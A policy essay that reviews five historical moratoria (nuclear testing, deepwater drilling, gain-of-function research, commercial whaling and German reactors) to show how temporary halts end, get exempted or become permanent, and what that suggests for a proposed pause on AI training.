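In the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tested hydrogen bombs in the open air, and the fallout frightened people around the world. In March 1958 the Soviet government announced that it would stop testing, which put pressure on Washington to do the same. Scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer to discuss whether cheating on a test ban could be detected. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the scientists concluded that a network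 of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions as small as five kilotons. They left it unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor justified an inspection.

Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), issued the day after the meeting ended, offered to stop nuclear weapons tests for one year from the start of treaty talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. No law or treaty required anyone to stop. Under the agreement he hoped for, the United States would renew the halt one year at a time, and only if inspections were working and wider arms control was making progress. The two sides never set up the inspections.

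The talks began on 31 October, and all three governments used the ten weeks' notice to hold more tests. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 116 tests in 1958, up from 55 the year before. AI companies would have the same reason to hurry if a government announced a pause on training in advance. The Soviet Union tested twice more in November, after the talks had begun. Eisenhower wrote in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that these tests released the United States from its offer, but that it would hold off testing for the time being.

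No country tested a nuclear weapon in 1959. That December, with no treaty in sight, President Eisenhower announced in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the moratorium would expire at the end of the year. The United States still didn't resume testing, but it promised only to give notice before it did. For its last 20 months, the moratorium depended on neither side wanting to test first.

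American weapons laboratories also found an exception. In June 1959 two designers at Los Alamos warned that some weapons in the stockpile might produce a nuclear explosion if a crash set off their conventional explosives at a single point. Designers normally checked for this fault with a nuclear test. The laboratory instead proposed "hydronuclear" experiments, which used too little uranium or plutonium for a nuclear explosion. Eisenhower approved them without a public announcement, on the understanding that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test".

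Thorn and Westervelt (1987), in *Hydronuclear Experiments*, report that Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments underground. The largest released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The laboratory used the results to correct one weapon design. When a bomber carrying the corrected weapon later crashed at Palomares, Spain, the explosives in one bomb went off without causing a nuclear explosion. They estimate that the old design would have been more than a thousand times as likely to cause a significant nuclear explosion.

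They conclude that a country that relies on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble during a test moratorium. Both men wrote for the laboratory that wanted to test, but the fault they describe was real. The experiments also preserved some of the skills the laboratory would need when testing resumed. The United States alone decided what counted as a test, and with no inspectors, other governments had no say.

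Military leaders in the United States and the Soviet Union pressed for new tests, and the American public came to agree with them. In a July 1961 Gallup poll, supporters of testing outnumbered opponents by two to one, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, during a crisis over Berlin, and the United States followed within weeks. There were 71 tests in 1961 and 178 in 1962, the most in any year on record.

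Countries carried out 252 tests from 1959 to 1962, a period that includes all but the first two months of the moratorium, up from 228 in the previous four years. This suggests that the governments mostly postponed their tests. It doesn't prove that the moratorium increased testing, because the numbers were already rising steeply. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

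Inspections remained the main obstacle to a treaty. The United States had wanted about 20 visits a year to suspicious sites in the Soviet Union, and President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would accept two or three at most. He admitted in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

In 1963 the negotiators avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required visits. They finished the treaty in 12 days. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. The ban was acceptable because countries could test underground instead, and nearly three-quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place there. Burr and Montford call the treaty a success for public health but think it helped the superpowers keep developing weapons.

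The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 244 nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962, after the 1958 testing moratorium broke down. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty allowed underground tests, which the moratorium had covered. Matthew Barnett counts the moratorium as a halt that governments later made permanent, but that omits the resumed tests and the treaty's narrower scope.

### Deepwater drilling: a court objects to the reasons

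On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people and starting the largest oil spill in American history. On 28 May, while oil was still leaking, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, which governs offshore leasing, let him stop any operation that threatened serious harm, so he didn't need approval from Congress.

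The order halted 33 rigs. BP could keep drilling relief wells to stop the leak, and companies could still produce oil from existing wells and drill in shallow water. These exceptions were little help to firms whose ships and shipyards served deepwater rigs. One of them, Hornbeck Offshore Services, sued on 7 June, and others soon joined it.

Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium 15 days later. Under American law, a court can set aside an agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency fails to connect the facts it found with the choice it made. In U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Order and Reasons* (2010), Feldman gave several reasons for thinking the companies would probably win on this ground:

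- **The experts disagreed.** The department's safety report implied that seven engineers had endorsed its recommendations. Five of them, along with three other experts, said publicly that they opposed a blanket moratorium. The draft they had reviewed proposed a halt only to exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet.
- **The boundary was unexplained.** The final order applied to any new well deeper than 500 feet, a depth the report never mentioned.
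- **Officials ignored a milder option.** They could have suspended each rig only until it met the new safety rules.

Feldman also objected to blaming a whole industry for one accident and asked, "Are all airplanes a danger because one was?" He accepted that a suspension based on a rational reading of the evidence could outweigh the harm to companies, but he didn't think Salazar's suspension was based on one. An American agency that halted AI training under an existing law would have to pass the same legal test.

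An appeals court refused to revive the order, so Salazar wrote a new one. The U.S. Department of the Interior announced it on 12 July in *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*, citing new evidence that the industry was poorly prepared for spills. The new order dropped the 500-foot boundary and defined the banned drilling by the equipment used. It covered mostly the same rigs and could last until 30 November, the month the first order would have ended.

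Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October. By then the department had written new rules on well design and on blowout preventers, the devices meant to seal a well if oil escapes. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* required each company's chief executive to certify that the company had complied. Companies also had to show that they could quickly get equipment to contain a blowout.

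Drilling did not restart as soon as Salazar lifted the suspension. Some companies called the new rules a "de facto moratorium", according to *Moratorium, Jobs, and Oil Revenue*, a page from the drilling trade group IADC. On 28 February 2011, more than four months after the suspension ended, the federal drilling regulator approved the first deepwater permit since the explosion (BOEMRE, 2011). That wait was about as long as the original order and its replacement had been in force. But the delay didn't last. BSEE, the regulator's successor, reported that the regulator had issued 165 permits for 46 deepwater wells by the time BP received its first new permit.

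The moratorium seems to have done much less economic damage than predicted. Government economists expected 8,000 to 12,000 job losses, and an industry group warned of more than 30,000. Aldy (2014), in *The Labor Market Impacts of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill*, compared employment on the coast with employment inland. In the five Louisiana parishes most dependent on offshore drilling, employment was 1.2 percent higher than the comparison predicted. But this figure combines the effects of the moratorium, the spill and the huge clean-up, which created many jobs and may have hidden some of the moratorium's harm.

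### Virus research: from a pause to a review and back

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The controversial kind makes a dangerous virus spread more easily or cause worse disease, so scientists can learn which natural mutations to watch for. Critics fear such a virus could escape. After bird flu experiments caused an outcry, researchers voluntarily halted such work in early 2012. In 2014, American government laboratories had several safety accidents.

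On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It needed no legislation because it controlled the grants, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. An agency head could exempt a project urgently needed for public health or national security.

The Congressional Research Service (2022) counts 18 affected projects, while Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over* reports that Francis Collins, then head of the NIH, put the number at 21 and said that 10 later received exemptions. By Collins's figures, the pause ultimately stopped about half the projects it first covered. It hurt a few laboratories, which could usually do other work. In two cases, funders redirected the money to other research within the same grants.

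The government planned to keep the pause on funding gain-of-function research until officials had developed a new policy, which took just over three years. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) announced the end of the pause on 19 December. Under the new policy, a proposal to create a more dangerous pandemic virus would go to a health department committee after the usual scientific review. The committee would consider whether the work was scientifically sound and whether its benefits justified the risks.

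This worked much like a licensing system, but few projects went through it. ASPR's *Research Reviews*, from the health department's preparedness office, lists only four reviews during the system's existence. The low number could mean that few scientists wanted to do such work or that the criteria were too narrow to catch it. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reported that experts had welcomed the new system, but some thought it left important questions open, such as how to publish dangerous results.

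The Covid-19 pandemic made the subject much more political, because some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory. The Biden administration wrote a broader review policy that was due to start in May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a new one. He also ended funding for this research in countries such as China and Iran. In less than eleven years, the government had gone from a pause to case-by-case review and back to a pause.

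### Whaling: a review that never restored the catch

Whaling already had an international regulator when campaigners asked for a ban. The International Whaling Commission, whose members are governments, sets catch limits in a schedule attached to a 1946 treaty. In July 1982 it voted 25 to 7 to set all commercial limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. Many of the governments that voted for the ban had no whaling industry to lose. Vegetable and mineral oils had already replaced whale oil in most uses, and few countries ate much whale meat.

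The whaling ban took up one paragraph of the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, which also committed the commission to assessing the effects on whale stocks and considering other limits by 1990. Supporters could therefore present it as a temporary halt while scientists gathered better evidence.

Governments that wanted to continue whaling had several ways to do so:

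- **Objection.** Under the treaty, a member that objects in time is not bound by a change to the schedule. International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records objections from Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union. Peru and Japan later withdrew theirs.
- **Research permits.** The treaty lets governments license the killing of whales for science. Japan used such permits after it gave up its objection, and allowed the sale of the meat.
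- **Leaving and rejoining.** Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it quit the commission in 1992. It returned ten years later with a formal reservation to the ban, which some members refused to accept.

The ban also never applied to whaling by indigenous communities for their own needs.

Iceland promised with its reservation not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while negotiations on new rules were making progress, according to the International Whaling Commission's *2002 Special Meeting*. It began setting commercial quotas in 2006. Norway, under pressure from its fishing industry, had announced in 1992 that it would resume commercial whaling (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

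The Animal Welfare Institute (2018), a campaign group, calculated that Japan, Norway and Iceland had killed 38,539 whales since the moratorium took effect. That is about 1,200 a year, compared with more than 60,000 a year worldwide in the early 1960s, so the exemptions did not restore whaling to its old scale. The moratorium doesn't account for the whole drop, because whalers had already killed most of the large whales and the commission had reduced many quotas before 1982.

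The review produced a method for calculating safe catches. The marine biologist Sidney Holt explains that the commission's members agreed on a tested procedure but never put it into practice, because they couldn't agree on how to make sure whalers followed the rules. The scientists had largely done the work set out in the 1982 text, but the catch limits stayed at zero. Japan left the commission in 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and ended its Antarctic hunts.

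An AI pause could get stuck in the same way. Suppose a treaty halted training until scientists found a reliable way to make advanced models safe. Even if they found one, the halt could continue because governments disagreed about how to check that companies were using it.

### German reactors: unlawful, but permanent

In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government allowed Germany's oldest nuclear plants to run for 8 more years and the rest for 14 more. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan. Within days, Merkel ordered a three-month shutdown of all reactors that had started operating by the end of 1980. She had no agreement with their owners, according to The Electricity Forum's *Germany shutting down pre-1980 reactors*.

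State ministries, which supervised the plants, issued the orders under existing nuclear law. Seven reactors came under the age rule, and an eighth, Krümmel, was already offline because of technical problems. The nine newer reactors were exempt. World Nuclear News' *German nuclear shutdown unlawful* notes that the government acted without independent advice from regulators on the plants' safety. The government afterwards asked a reactor safety commission and an ethics commission for advice, and the ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade.

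Parliament accepted this by 513 votes to 79 in June. The eight closed reactors would never restart, and the other nine would close in stages by the end of 2022. The last three closed in April 2023, after the government allowed a short delay when Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted gas supplies.

The main losers were four large energy companies. One of them, RWE, sued over its two reactors at Biblis, and in 2013 a court in the state of Hesse ruled that the state had closed them unlawfully. Germany's highest administrative court upheld that ruling, according to Power Magazine's *Forced Closure of Nuclear Plant Is Unlawful, German Supreme Court Rules*. One fault was that officials had not given RWE a proper chance to respond. Industrial Info Resources, a trade publication, put the company's loss during the three months at €187 million.

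The ruling did not reopen the reactors, because by then their closure rested on an act of parliament. RWE could only seek damages. EnBW, another energy company, sought damages for the moratorium, but DW's *EnBW loses nuclear damages case* (2016) reports that a court in Bonn rejected its claim because it had not challenged the order at once.

Matthew Barnett cites Germany's nuclear moratorium as a temporary halt that governments extended. Germany's policy of leaving nuclear power predated the moratorium. An earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Merkel had reversed course only months before Fukushima by extending reactors' operating lives. The country also had a large anti-nuclear movement and could replace the lost electricity with coal, gas, imports and renewable energy. A halt is easier to make permanent when much of the public already wanted one. Pollsters have found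 majorities for an AI pause, but no country has had an AI phase-out law to return to.

### Five common responses

Governments, courts and companies responded to these measures in five main ways:

| Response | Where it happened | Conditions that went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge in court | Drilling, German reactors | Officials acted quickly under an old law and gave weak reasons or skipped steps; the losers could afford lawyers |
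| Exemption | Nuclear tests, whaling, virus research | Each government or agency could decide on its own exceptions |
| Expiry | Nuclear tests | Nobody could enforce the halt, and each side feared that the other would gain by ending it |
| Replacement by a licensing system | Drilling, virus research | A public body already controlled permits or grants and could attach new conditions |
| Entrenchment | Whaling, German reactors | A treaty or statute kept the ban in place, most of its supporters lost little, and substitutes existed |

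One measure could provoke several of these responses. A court ruled against the drilling moratorium, and stricter permits then replaced it. The whaling ban has lasted partly because its strongest opponents could avoid being bound by it. If Norway had been bound, it might have fought harder to end the ban for everyone.

Court challenges changed less than the companies hoped. Judges in both countries objected to how officials had reached their decisions, but did not rule that a government could never impose such a halt. Salazar issued a better-argued order, and the German parliament passed a law. The timing of the rulings also mattered, because Feldman ruled while drilling companies could still benefit, whereas the German judgment came long after parliament had acted.

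The outcome when governments can't agree also seems to matter a great deal. The test moratorium and the whaling ban came with similar promises of further negotiation. Disagreement weakened the moratorium because each government was free to resume testing if talks failed. It preserves the whaling ban because changing the catch limits from zero takes three-quarters of the votes cast. If 80 governments vote, 21 can keep the ban in place.

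Proposals for an AI pause differ in the same way. The halt in the 2023 open letter could have ended without any agreement on safety protocols, while the ban on superintelligence proposed in 2025 would last as long as scientists disagreed. Neither text named a body to decide whether the safety work was finished, so governments would have to choose one before they knew which outcome they were choosing.

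These patterns are only suggestive. Like the successful rules considered earlier, these five cases are well known partly because they make good stories. With so few cases, it is also easy to find a condition that seems to explain them. If someone listed 20 yes-or-no characteristics for each measure and filled in the answers by tossing a coin, there would be about a 72 percent chance that at least one characteristic perfectly separated the two entrenched bans from the other three measures.

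The label an episode gets also depends on when it is judged. The test moratorium would have looked like a failure in 1962, but by 1964 it could have been seen as a step towards a treaty. In 2018 case-by-case review seemed to have cleanly replaced the pause on virus research, but in 2025 the government imposed another halt.
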